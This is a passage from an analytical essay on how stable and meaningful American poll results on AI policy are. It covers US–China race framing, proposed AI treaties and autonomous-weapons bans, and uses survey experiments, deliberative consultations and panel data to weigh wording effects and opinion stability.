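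Another check is whether support falls as a policy's drawbacks increase. Anyone who would slow AI development even if it meant losing the lead should also support slowing it when the lead is safe. The 2026 polls fit this pattern, since 77% chose stopping or slowing when Quinnipiac mentioned no drawback, and people split when Politico mentioned falling behind. People answering at random wouldn't have reacted to that mention. But people who improvise from whatever comes to mind would have, because it gave them a reason to say no. The check can therefore rule out random guessing by most of the public, but it can't show that people had considered the risk of falling behind before the pollster mentioned it.

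### Results that depend on the wording

Americans prefer caution to speed on AI under most question wordings. Majorities said AI was moving too fast, rather than too slowly or at the right pace, in polls by AP-NORC (64%), Pew (63%) and YouGov for The Economist (71%, as reported by TechRadar). Majorities also supported safety rules in simple questions, in questions that mentioned slower development and in Change Research's question about losing the lead. Most voters in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted the government to write new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). No clear majority of the whole public favoured speed in any of the 2026 trade-off questions.

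The size of the majority is much less dependable. Support for stopping AI ranged from 30%, when people could choose to slow it down instead, to more than two-thirds for the Sanders–Casar proposal. A politician who promised to halt AI based on the second figure might find that many supporters only wanted to slow it down.

Wording matters most when polls ask whether to slow AI development at the risk of falling behind. Politico's respondents were split on this, so a slightly different question could have produced a majority on either side. Supporters of a race with China could ask about "surrendering the lead", and supporters of restraint could ask about "taking time to make AI safe".

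## Do the answers survive arguments and new information?

A pollster who mentions China in a question gives people a small argument. Researchers can do this more openly by keeping the question the same and presenting a longer argument before people answer.

In a real debate over an AI treaty, voters would hear supporters warn about losing control of AI and opponents warn that China might cheat. If most voters who backed the treaty changed their minds after one argument against it, a poll taken before the debate would be a poor guide to public opinion afterwards.

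Pollsters can test whether answers survive an argument by asking people a question, giving them the argument and asking again. This shows how many people switch, but respondents can see what the pollster is doing. Pollsters can also give the argument to a random part of the sample and compare its answers with everyone else's. People then have no earlier answer to defend or revise, but researchers see only the overall difference between the groups. With either design, someone who skims past the argument will look as firm as someone who thought about it and rejected it.

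### The arms-race experiment of 2018

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, researchers on AI governance, tested arguments about an AI arms race on 2,000 Americans, and they published the results in 2019. The experiment is a useful example of the method, but it predates ChatGPT, so its percentages are weak evidence of opinion in 2026. The Centre for the Governance of AI has published the full wording and results in *Appendix B*.

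Everyone first read that the United States and China were beginning an "AI arms race" and investing billions of dollars in surveillance, autonomous weapons and other systems. The control group read nothing else. Each of the other three groups also read a short article:

- The nationalist article argued for much more government investment to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a national security official, which compared the contest to the race for nuclear weapons.
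- The article on war risks warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they couldn't control. It quoted Elon Musk, who thought that competition over AI was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking, who feared a catastrophe but also hoped that AI could be used for the good of the world.

Everyone then rated two statements in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

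| Article | People | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risks | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The articles hardly changed how many people agreed with either statement. With about 500 people in each group, chance alone can produce gaps of up to 6 percentage points, and none of the gaps in agreement was larger than about 3. The nationalist article didn't increase support for military investment at all.

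The article on war risks had the only clear effect. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that it reduced agreement with investing by 27%. The share who agreed fell only from 49% to 46%, so the 27% probably refers to the drop in people's average score. If "strongly agree" counts as 2, "strongly disagree" as −2 and "don't know" is left out, the average fell from 0.62 to 0.43, or by about 31%. Fewer people agreed strongly (18%, compared with 23% of the control group) and more disagreed.

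Even this effect may have been a fluke. Zhang and Dafoe tested three articles on two statements, six comparisons in all. If no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one comparison would look statistically significant. The common humanity article contained the same warning about catastrophic accidents but didn't reduce support for investing, so the effect came either from Musk's mention of a world war or from chance.

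Many people wanted both investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so people who supported one policy were about as likely as anyone else to support the other. GovAI also reports that 29% of those who favoured cooperation favoured investment too. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation, which implies a share close to that of the whole sample, about 48%.

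People can support both military investment and cooperation after careful thought, since a country can build up its military while negotiating. They may also support both because they tend to agree with statements, or because they have not noticed that one policy might undermine the other. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that people had not noticed, and suggested testing longer articles or videos explaining how military investment could make cooperation less likely.

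More than a third of the control group took neither side on investing, saying either that they didn't know or that they neither agreed nor disagreed. The share was about as large in the other groups, so reading an article didn't help people make up their minds.

Three articles barely changed Americans' opinions about the arms race in 2018, but this does not show that those opinions were firm. The control group had also read about an arms race with China, so everyone had China in mind before answering. The experiment measured only the effect of adding a further paragraph, which may be much smaller than the effect of mentioning China at all.

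### Asking again after a warning about China

Six years later, a warning about the threat of a Chinese lead had a much larger effect, in the poll that measured views on the speed of AI development before and after the warning. America's New Majority Project (2024) surveyed 2,000 registered voters online between 11 and 14 May 2024. The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates carried out the survey with Gingrich360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich.

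| | First answer | After considering China |
|---|---|---|
| As quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |
| Limits on development | 66% | 50% |
| No preference | 15% | 17% |

Support for fast development rose by 14 points. The share with no preference didn't fall, so the rise didn't come from undecided people making up their minds. At least 16% of voters, or about a quarter of those who had wanted limits, stopped choosing limits.

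Still, at least 10% of voters accepted the warning but didn't want AI developed as fast as possible. America's New Majority Project reported that 43% agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to Americans' safety than rapid AI development at home, but only 33% then chose the fastest development.

The conservative sponsor asked people to consider a Chinese lead, but didn't then raise the risk of an AI system that nobody could control and ask its question a third time. So the 14 points measure how far opinion moved after a warning from only one side of the debate.

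Several things could explain why this warning changed people's answers when the nationalist article of 2018 did not. Respondents to the New Majority poll first answered before hearing about the Chinese threat, whereas Zhang and Dafoe mentioned China to everybody at the start. Asking the same people twice may also have inflated the shift. Finally, the choice between speed and limits is about AI in general, while the 2018 statement was about military investment, which people may have linked with China anyway.

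Any treaty would face the argument that China would cheat. In the same poll, 74% didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI, and only 4% trusted it a great deal. Some people may want a treaty with inspections because they expect cheating, so this distrust doesn't necessarily turn people against a treaty. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans saw AI partly as a national competition, but that many also trusted international bodies to oversee it.

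### Who else has the weapon?

Military AI provides an earlier example of opinions that depend on what other countries are doing. Polls had found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners had argued that this opposition was a reason to consider the weapons illegal, because the laws of war refer to the "dictates of public conscience".

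The political scientist Michael Horowitz pointed out in 2016 that those polls had asked about the weapons without any context. He varied the scenario in two survey experiments and found that Americans were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if doing so would protect American troops.

These people weren't necessarily making up their answers on the spot, since a person can reasonably oppose a weapon that nobody has and support matching one that an enemy is building. But given Horowitz's results, a majority against autonomous weapons may not be a majority for giving them up in all circumstances. Likewise, a poll that finds support for slowing down AI in general doesn't show what people would want if they learned that China was speeding up.

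### When people hear both sides

A result like the New Majority poll's could mean that many people's support for limits is shallow, because a single warning changed it. Alternatively, the poll may exaggerate the warning's effect, because in a real debate people would also hear the reply.

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested the second idea in 2007. Most earlier experiments had shown people an argument from one side or no argument at all, according to adambrown.info's *Framing public opinion in competitive democracies*, a summary of the study. Chong and Druckman instead prepared a strong and a weak argument for each side of an issue and gave people different combinations. The issues included whether to limit a city's growth, which people could see as protecting green space or as harming the economy, and whether an extremist group should be allowed to rally.

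Strong arguments from opposite sides largely cancelled out when people heard them together. But a strong argument usually swayed people more than a weak one, even when they heard the weak one more often. So hearing both sides may not return opinion to where it started if one side has stronger arguments.

The theory that people average whatever thoughts come to mind predicts something similar. In the earlier example, two extra thoughts about China reduced a person's chance of supporting a treaty from 60% to 43%. Two more about losing control of AI would raise it to 56%.

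Chong and Druckman (2010) tested in experiments what happens when people hear the two sides at different times. When people heard both sides together, the arguments again cancelled out. When days or weeks separated the arguments, most people gave more weight to the later one. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) explain that people find earlier arguments harder to recall as time passes. But people who evaluated each argument carefully when they heard it had steadier opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard first.

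These findings suggest that the New Majority poll's 14-point shift is larger than the lasting effect of one warning would be. The pollsters measured it within the same survey, before people could forget the warning or hear a reply. But politicians who oppose a slowdown keep bringing up China. President Trump was still citing it in the autumn of 2026, and people have little time to forget a warning they hear every week.

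When opposing arguments cancel out, that also doesn't prove that people have firm opinions. Someone with no settled view might move one way after the first argument and back after the second. The totals would look stable, so a poll taken before the debate would predict the result afterwards, even though many of the opinions in it were weak.

### The Maryland consultations

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives people arguments from both sides before asking their opinion. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, on the 2024 survey, describes how people read a short briefing about a policy, evaluate arguments for and against it, and then recommend what their elected officials should do. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports that experts from each side of the debate review the material to make sure it is accurate and includes the strongest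 arguments.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a survey that 1,202 adults took online in July and August 2025. The survey lasted about 20 minutes and included a briefing on how AI programs differ from older software, what benefits people expect from them and what worries some experts. The briefing also mentioned that other experts considered fears of uncontrollable AI exaggerated.

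The survey then presented one proposal at a time. People rated each argument from "very convincing" to "very unconvincing" and read the proposal again. They scored it from 0 ("not at all acceptable") to 10 ("very acceptable"), then said whether they favoured or opposed it.

The only treaty in the 2025 survey was a ban on autonomous weapons. It would require a human to decide whether a weapon fired and would allow a United Nations agency to inspect members' weapons. People rated four arguments, in the order shown here.

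| Argument | Side | Very or somewhat convincing | Very convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that operate on their own are too risky, and a swarm of drones could kill thousands of civilians | For | 81% | 48% |
| AI weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer, and countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage | Against | 60% | 22% |
| Existing treaties already prohibit weapons that kill indiscriminately | Against | 64% | 24% |
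| Nobody will know how well these weapons work until they are used in war, and enemies might hack them | For | 74% | 34% |

In the end, 74% favoured working towards the treaty and 26% opposed it. When they scored its acceptability out of 10, 66% gave it more than 5, 18% gave it a 5 ("just tolerable"), and 16% gave it less than 5.

Many people found both sides convincing. Of the first two arguments, 81% found one convincing and 60% the other, so at least 41% must have found both convincing. At least 38% found the second argument against the treaty convincing but favoured the treaty anyway. Some may have called every argument convincing out of politeness, but others probably had real doubts about the treaty and decided that its benefits were greater, which is a good way to reach an opinion.

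The first argument against the treaty combined the safety of soldiers with the danger of others having autonomous weapons, the two points that had made Horowitz's respondents more favourable to such weapons. Those points didn't produce a majority against a ban here. This may be partly because people also heard arguments for the treaty, and partly because a treaty would restrict other countries too, whereas Horowitz asked about American weapons.

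The debate wasn't perfectly balanced. Arguments for the treaty came both first and last, and Chong and Druckman's work suggests that order can matter, although less when the arguments come close together. The final summary also began "The US is actively working with other nations". Some people may have read this as describing existing policy, but the United States did not support a ban.

The order of the arguments can't explain all of the Maryland results, however. One proposal would make new AI programs pass tests before banks, employers and others could use them for important decisions. It had five arguments on each side, and the last one was against. Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each argument in favour convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for those against, and 79% supported the proposal.

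None of the arguments in the 2025 survey named China, which is a more serious limitation for AI foreign policy. The closest was the warning that countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage. So the survey shows that support for a ban was high after people had read several objections, but not how high it would have been if they had also read the objection that moved opinion in the New Majority poll.

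### Did the arguments make a difference?

The Maryland researchers didn't ask people's opinions before presenting the arguments, so their consultations can't show how many changed their minds. A rough substitute is to compare the consultations with surveys in which the same researchers asked about treaties without presenting any arguments.

The 2024 consultation asked 3,610 registered voters about a treaty on weapons and another on the most powerful AI systems, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, members of the treaty on "large-scale" AI programs would agree on rules ensuring that humans could always shut these programs down, and an international agency would inspect members' projects. Countries that didn't join would come under pressure to accept inspections too.

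In 2026 the researchers asked a much shorter question in competitive states and congressional districts. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?*, people said whether they favoured or opposed "an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs", without reading a briefing or any arguments. A national survey that February seems to have used the same wording. The 2026 figures come from the program's *Common Ground 2026*.

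| Survey | Format | Favour a treaty on large-scale AI | Favour a treaty banning autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, 3,610 registered voters | Briefing and arguments | 77% | 81% |
| July–August 2025, 1,202 adults | Briefing and arguments | Not asked | 74% |
| February 2026, 2,509 adults | Short question | 77% | 79% |
| May–June 2026, 19,564 adults in 11 states and 28 districts | Short question | 70–84% | 69–84% |

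Support for the treaty on large-scale AI was 77% in both national surveys. Specifying inspections and presenting objections don't seem to have reduced support, even though the Program for Public Consultation (2024) reported that majorities found many of the opposing arguments convincing, including that international agencies might abuse their power.

This is evidence that support for a treaty is real, but the comparison isn't an experiment. The surveys were two years apart and sampled different populations. Support could have risen between 2024 and 2026 while the missing arguments made no difference, or the arguments could have persuaded as many people to support a treaty as to oppose one.

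The identical totals may hide some changes within the parties. In 2024, 84% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans favoured the treaty on large-scale AI. In 2026, 82% and 78% did. Republicans may have become more worried about AI in those two years. Or warnings about international agencies may have put some Republicans off in 2024, and fewer may have thought of this objection in 2026, when nobody mentioned it.

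All these surveys made people choose between "favour" and "oppose", without an "unsure" option. If 30% of people had no opinion and split evenly between the two answers, 62% of the public would still actually support a treaty. If that 30% all said "favour" because a treaty sounded sensible, actual support would be 47%, compared with 23% opposed. Supporters would outnumber opponents either way, but they might not be a majority of the public.

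The 2026 surveys also tested proposals that the researchers expected to be popular. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), they chose policies that had won support from both parties in earlier consultations. The surveys are therefore good evidence about the treaties on the list, but not about how often Americans agree on policy in general.

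### Why informed answers may not predict a real debate

A consultation estimates what people would think if they spent time on an issue and heard a fair debate. Most voters will never do this. Suppose 77% of people who work through a briefing support a treaty, but only one voter in ten learns that much about it, and the rest split 55 to 45 in favor after months of slogans. Overall support would be about 57%. The consultation would have measured informed opinion correctly, but it would be 20 points too high as a forecast of public support.

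The people who complete a consultation are also unusually attentive. The Maryland researchers removed anyone who failed an attention check or went through the first part of the survey at roughly three times the average reading speed. The people who remain are more likely to have read the arguments, but this screening also removes some of the people most likely to vote based on a headline.

Even among those who stayed, people who had followed AI less tended to be less enthusiastic. In the 2025 survey, 46% of independents had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, compared with 27% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats. After the same briefing and arguments, 63% of independents favoured the autonomous weapons treaty, compared with 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Independents may differ in other ways, such as trusting government less. But if knowing less about AI was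 part of the reason for their lower support, the 20-minute survey didn't eliminate its effect.

Voters also pay attention to who is making an argument. The Maryland arguments weren't attributed to anyone, so people had to judge them on their content. In a real debate, a Republican might hear from Trump that a treaty would help China, and a Democrat might support it partly because Trump was against it. The two sides probably wouldn't get equal time either, and if one of them spent most of its money in the final week, its arguments would be the freshest in people's minds.

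It is easy to favour "actively working with other nations" on a treaty, but a finished treaty would have terms that people could dislike, such as foreign inspectors in American laboratories or limits on their employers. Although the 2024 consultation mentioned inspections, people had no reason to imagine them at their own workplace.

A better experiment would randomly divide people into four groups and ask all of them about the same AI treaty. One group would first read nothing, another would read that China might cheat, a third would read that humans might lose control of AI, and the fourth would read both arguments. Zhang and Dafoe had no group that read both sides, and the Maryland surveys had no random group that read neither. With about 770 people in each group, a gap of more than 5 percentage points between two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance. Asking the same people again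 a month later would show how much of any change had lasted.

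## Do the same people give the same answers months later?

Support for a treaty on large-scale AI was 77% in the University of Maryland's national surveys of February 2024 and February 2026. The surveys questioned different people, so they don't show how many people switched sides. As many as 46% of the public could have done so, half in each direction, without changing the total. That is more than the roughly 35% who would have switched if everyone had answered at random, with a 77% chance of saying "favour" each time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23).

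A change in the total is just as ambiguous. If support rises by five points, 5% of people may have changed their minds, or 25% may have moved toward support and 20% away from it. Only a panel can show which happened.

### Surveys that question new people each time

Most repeated surveys on AI question different people each time. Quinnipiac University polled separate samples in March and September 2026. In *Support for AI Development* (2026), the sociologist Jason Jones describes an automated survey that has recruited 11 new people a day since April 2024 and asked how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". On a scale from −3 to +3, average support was 0.99 in the first 30 daily results and 0.46 in the last 30, which ended in May 2026. Jones estimates that support rose until about April 2025 and then fell.

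A daily series is good for dating a shift in opinion, but it can't show which people changed. In Jones's data, Republicans have supported AI development more than Democrats have since December 2024, the month after Donald Trump won the presidency. Some Republicans may have come to like AI more, or some people who already liked it may have started calling themselves Republicans.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Americans in 2021 and 2023, and excluded anyone who had taken part before to keep the samples comparable. This was sensible for tracking the public as a whole, since a survey can make people think about a subject they would otherwise have ignored. But it means we can't tell whether the 63% who supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in 2023 would have supported one a few months later. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn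 and colleagues, 2023) likewise compared the totals from 1,000 Americans in 2018 and 1,000 in 2020, and found that opposition to military uses of AI had grown slightly.

### The Annenberg panel

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed the same group of people twice in 2026. In February and March, 65% of the 1,330 adults surveyed said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. In June and July, 68% said so. Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) shows that 1,241 people, 93% of the original sample, took part both times.

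Annenberg published the correlation between people's spring and summer answers for four questions. It was 0.66 for how often they used AI, 0.64 for the impact they expected AI to have on the United States, 0.56 for how much they had heard about AI, and 0.55 for whether they wanted new data centres in their area. So people's expectations of AI's impact were about as consistent as their reports of how often they used it.

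These correlations are higher than the 0.3 to 0.5 typical of Converse's panel, but Converse's interviews were two years apart and Annenberg's were only about four months apart. Freeder and colleagues found unusually steady answers in another panel with a gap of less than four months, and thought the short gap was probably the reason. The correlation for AI's impact also covers only 1,089 people. The other 12% of the panel presumably said "not sure" at least once, and they may have had the weakest opinions.

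Annenberg didn't publish a correlation for the question about regulation. It reported that the share saying "too little" rose by 3.4 points among people interviewed twice, but this is a net change, so it doesn't show how many people switched answers. The margin of error, 3.7 points either way, is a clue to that number, because the margin is wider when more people switch.

If we score each person +1 for switching to "too little", −1 for switching away from it and 0 for neither, the variance of the scores is almost exactly the share of people who switched. The margin of error of 3.7 points implies a standard error of 1.89 points (3.7 ÷ 1.96). After weighting, the 1,241 people gave about as much precision as an unweighted sample of 743 (1,241 ÷ the survey's design effect of 1.67). Multiplying the squared standard error by this sample size gives the share who switched, about 27% (0.0189² × 743).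 The table applies the same method to two other answers.

| Answer | Spring total | Summer total | Switched to this answer (estimate) | Switched away from it (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | 19% | 7% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | 15% | 12% |
| AI's impact on the United States will be negative | 42% | 39% | 13% | 14% |

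These estimates assume that weighting affected the individual changes as much as it affected the survey overall. One check is the question about data centres, where the estimated switching implies a correlation of about 0.50 between opposing them in spring and in summer. This is close to the 0.55 that Annenberg published for the full range of answers.

Nearly three times as many people became opposed to data centres as stopped opposing them, so much of that change was probably real. On regulation, an estimated 27% of people gave a different answer within months, but most of the switches cancelled out and the total rose by only about three points. If people had answered at random, with the same totals, about 44% would have switched, which suggests that many people did have an opinion on regulation.

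Annenberg's only question about China, in the spring survey, asked what impact AI would have on "relations between the United States and China", according to its spring report. 43% expected a negative impact and 5% a positive one, while 30% weren't sure, the highest share unsure about any of the seven subjects listed. The summer report relabelled the question "U.S. competition with China", which could mean something different, since AI might damage relations with China and also help the United States to compete.

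None of these surveys, including Annenberg's, reports how stable individuals' answers are on an AI treaty, a pause or the race with China. The nearest evidence is from other foreign policy questions. For example, interviewers asked a panel about getting along with Russia in January and June 1980. Half the panel gave consistent answers, compared with about 30% expected by chance. That puts consistency 29% of the way from chance to perfect (20 ÷ 70). The equivalent figure for Annenberg's question on regulation is about 40%. The comparison is rough because the Russia question had more answer categories, but it suggests that opinions about dealing with a rival power may be less stable than opinions about rules at home.

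### Telling real change from noise

The direction in which people's answers change can be more informative than the number of changes. The General Social Survey interviewed the same Americans in 2006, 2008 and 2010, as a financial crisis unfolded. It asked how much confidence they had in the people running banks and other financial institutions, and they could answer "a great deal", "only some" or "hardly any". The next table uses individual answers from Hout and Hastings (2012), *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*.

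| Interval | Lost confidence | Gained confidence | Gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2008 | 31% | 15% | 54% |
| 2008 to 2010 | 39% | 8% | 53% |

Almost the same share of people kept their answer in the two intervals, but those who switched between 2008 and 2010 were nearly five times as likely to lose confidence in banks as to gain it. Counting how many people switched would therefore have missed the change after 2008. The 8% who gained confidence just after a banking crisis give a rough idea of how much switching is noise.

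Hout and Hastings used three interviews to separate reliability from stability, as Erikson did with Converse's panel. Across 265 items in the General Social Survey, average reliability was 0.88 for facts, such as age and education, and 0.66 for attitudes.

If Annenberg's questions were as reliable as the average attitude question, dividing by 0.66 would give a stability of 0.97 for AI's expected impact and 0.83 for local data centres. Almost all the inconsistency on AI's impact would then be measurement error, while some opinions on data centres would really have changed. These figures are only illustrative, partly because Hout and Hastings used a type of correlation that tends to be higher for questions with few possible answers. A third Annenberg interview would allow a proper estimate.

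The method can fail badly when events between interviews disrupt people's answers. It assumes that people's opinions at the first interview affect those at the third only through their opinions at the second. Hout and Hastings got a reliability of 10, when the maximum should be 1, for a question about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. Barack Obama had replaced George W. Bush between the second and third interviews, so people's answers in 2006 and 2010 were about different administrations and hardly correlated. The formula divides by that correlation, which inflated the result. A question about trusting the president to negotiate an AI treaty could have the same problem.

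Even without such events, the estimates can be imprecise. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that they vary widely from sample to sample, especially when opinions are unstable, and that small departures from the method's assumption can bias them a lot. In the earlier example, correlations of 0.40 and 0.38 gave a stability of 0.95. With 1,000 people, chance alone could easily turn the 0.38 into 0.33 or 0.43, making stability appear to be 0.83 or an impossible 1.08.

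### Asking several questions about one subject

Averaging the answers to several questions also reduces measurement error, and the gain is easy to calculate. Suppose a pollster asks five questions about an AI treaty, and the answers to any two of them correlate at 0.4. If the questions all measure the same opinion equally well, the reliability of the average is:

(5 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 0.77

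Averaging two questions would give a reliability of 0.57 and averaging ten would give 0.87, so each extra question helps less than the one before. The calculation also makes a panel with only two interviews more useful. If nobody's opinion changes, the five-question average should correlate at about 0.77 between interviews. If it correlates at only 0.60, some opinions must have changed, and the stability of the underlying opinions is about 0.78 (0.60 ÷ 0.77).

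Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, used averages of this kind to argue that Americans' opinions were much more stable than Converse thought. Their averages on broad subjects, such as the government's role in the economy, became more stable as they added questions. With enough questions, the averages were nearly as stable as party loyalty, which typically correlates at 0.75 to 0.85 between interviews.

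Freeder and colleagues confirmed that averaging answers to several questions helps moderately. Across six panels, the average correlation between interviews rose from 0.45 for a single economic question to 0.62 for four. In another panel with ten questions, it rose by about 0.2, but only a quarter of that gain came from the last five questions.

They also objected to what Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded from the gains. Averaging reduces random variation from any source, including variation in the opinions themselves, so the gains don't show that people had fixed opinions all along. If someone answers each question from whatever comes to mind, as Zaller and Feldman thought, five questions will draw on more of that person's thoughts than one, and the average will be steadier.

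### What an average can hide

A second objection is that an average can be stable even when it is a poor guide to views on any particular policy. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, asked Americans about twelve issues, including healthcare, guns and immigration, and repeated the questions with 515 of them about two months later. Answers on the same issue correlated at 0.56 on average, compared with only 0.13 for answers on different issues. Broockman concluded that people had lasting views on individual issues that their general ideology couldn't predict.

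A short calculation shows how misleading an average of those twelve issues could be. Suppose that answers on any two issues also correlate at 0.13 within a single interview. The average of all twelve would then correlate with itself between interviews at:

(0.56 + 11 × 0.13) ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.13) = 0.82

The average would be a poor guide to what people thought about a particular issue such as guns, even though a researcher could take the 0.82 as evidence that the public had a very stable outlook. The average would correlate at only about 0.37 with people's later answer on guns, compared with 0.56 for their earlier answer to the same question.

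Averaging people's answers across issues can also make them look more moderate than they are. On a typical issue, about 45% of Broockman's respondents chose a policy more extreme than either party's usual position. But many respondents were far to the left on some issues and far to the right on others, so their averages were near the middle.

The objection is weaker against Ansolabehere and colleagues, who averaged questions within a broad subject instead of across all of politics. It would apply strongly to an AI scale that combined questions about data centres, job losses, chatbots for children and a treaty with China. People's unease about AI might well look very stable on such a scale, but someone uneasy about the other topics could still oppose the treaty because they expected China to cheat. A scale meant to measure support for a treaty should therefore contain only questions about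 that treaty, and the pollster should publish the result for each question as well as the average.

### The study that would fill the gap

A panel on AI foreign policy could start with 3,000 adults chosen at random from the whole population. Researchers would interview them four times, six months apart, to help distinguish guesses from badly measured opinions. If 93% returned each time, as in Annenberg's panel, about 2,400 would complete all four interviews. Six months is long enough for most people to forget what they said, and the full 18 months would show whether changes lasted.

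The questionnaire would center on five questions about one clearly described treaty. They could cover whether the United States should sign, whether it should accept foreign inspectors, whether the limits should apply to the most powerful systems, whether countries that break the rules should face penalties, and whether the United States should stay in if China is slow to comply. Separate questions would cover a pause by the United States alone and slowing down at the risk of falling behind China. Every question would include a "not sure" option and keep the same wording throughout.

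The researchers should also ask about abortion, on which most people have settled views, and foreign aid, on which Converse found that many did not. If answers on the treaty were as steady as those on abortion, it would be hard to dismiss them as non-attitudes. If they were less steady than those on foreign aid, a majority for the treaty would deserve little weight. The researchers should also ask people where each party stands on the treaty, to check whether the steady answers come mainly from those who know.

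Repeated interviews might lead people to form opinions. The researchers could measure this by asking 1,000 new people the same questions in each round. If the panel gradually became more certain of its answers than the new people were, the interviews would probably be the cause.

The main statistic to report would be the share of people who took the same side of the treaty question all four times. If 62% supported the treaty in every round and everyone answered at random with those odds, only about 17% would do so (0.62⁴ + 0.38⁴). The share who took each side twice would also be important. In the earlier comparison, it was 22.5% when most people chose between the sides by coin toss and 13.5% when everyone had a real opinion but sometimes gave an answer that didn't match it. With 2,400 people and weighting like Annenberg's, the margin of error on such a figure would be about two points, small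 enough to distinguish the two cases.

The researchers should publish the number of people who gave each sequence of answers, including "not sure", so that others can test different explanations. Annenberg could do this for its question on regulation, using interviews it has already completed. It could also ask the same people its question about China again.

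## Do broader values give the answers a stable core?

Someone who has never heard of an AI treaty may have believed for thirty years that countries should solve their problems together, and can use that belief to answer a poll question about such a treaty. If most people answer from long-held beliefs like this one, polls on AI foreign policy measure something real, even though few respondents have thought about the subject.

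### A fickle public?

For much of the twentieth century, many scholars doubted that the public had stable values to draw on. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that people respond to simplified pictures of a world they can't observe. The political scientist Gabriel Almond wrote in 1950 that Americans had moods about foreign policy more than opinions. Part of his evidence was that the share of people naming foreign affairs as the country's most important problem rose and fell sharply in Gallup polls. But that question measures which problems are most on people's minds, and this can change while their opinions about, for example, the Soviet Union stay the same.

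Ole Holsti, who reviewed the debate in 1992, called this pessimistic view the Almond–Lippmann consensus and concluded that later research had undermined much of it. The largest body of evidence came from *The Rational Public* (1992), in which Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro covered half a century of American polls. They examined more than 1,000 questions that pollsters had repeated with identical wording, and on over half of them the overall results didn't change significantly. Opinion moved more abruptly on foreign policy than on domestic issues, but usually after a war, a crisis or some other event that gave people a reason to change their minds.

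This is good evidence against Almond's claim about moods, but much weaker against non-attitudes. Page and Shapiro compared totals, and Converse had already found that totals can hold steady while individuals switch sides. To show that something stable lies behind individuals' answers, researchers had to identify it.

### Reasoning from general outlooks

Converse had looked for links between people's opinions on different policies and found few. Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley argued in 1987 that he should have looked for links between those opinions and people's broader values. A person's views on defence spending and on trade may have little to do with each other, but each may follow from a broader value.

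Hurwitz and Peffley's model had three levels. Core values, such as beliefs about whether war is ever moral and whether one's own country is superior to others, were at the top. These shaped general postures, including militarism (a preference for military strength over negotiation) and isolationism. The postures in turn shaped positions on specific policies, such as nuclear weapons and relations with the Soviet Union. Hurwitz and Peffley found that people's postures predicted their positions well, even though most Americans knew little about the policies. But they assumed that influence ran from the general to the specific, and a single survey can't prove that it did.

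Other researchers, including Eugene Wittkopf, found that support for military force and support for international cooperation were largely separate outlooks, not opposite ends of one scale. This could explain why, in the 2018 arms-race experiment, Americans' views on investing in military AI were almost unrelated to their views on cooperating with China. If each answer comes from a different outlook, many people will sincerely want both the investment and the cooperation.

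In "A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy" (2017), which reports five survey experiments, Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff tested whether people need politicians to tell them how their values apply to a new issue. Learning what other ordinary people thought affected respondents at least as much as learning what political leaders thought. Kertzer and Zeitzoff concluded that the public has principles it can apply to foreign affairs, even though it may lack information about them.

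That conclusion matters for AI treaties because the parties have given voters so little guidance on them. A predisposition could keep people's answers stable even if they don't know where the parties stand. But the experiments are also slight evidence against a stable core. If hearing what their peers think can change people's answers, their principles evidently don't fully determine those answers.

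### Choosing between rules in seven countries

None of that research was about AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. They showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which one they preferred, a method called a conjoint experiment. A computer chose three features of each proposal at random:

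- The rules would strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would write them.
- They would apply at either the national or the international level.

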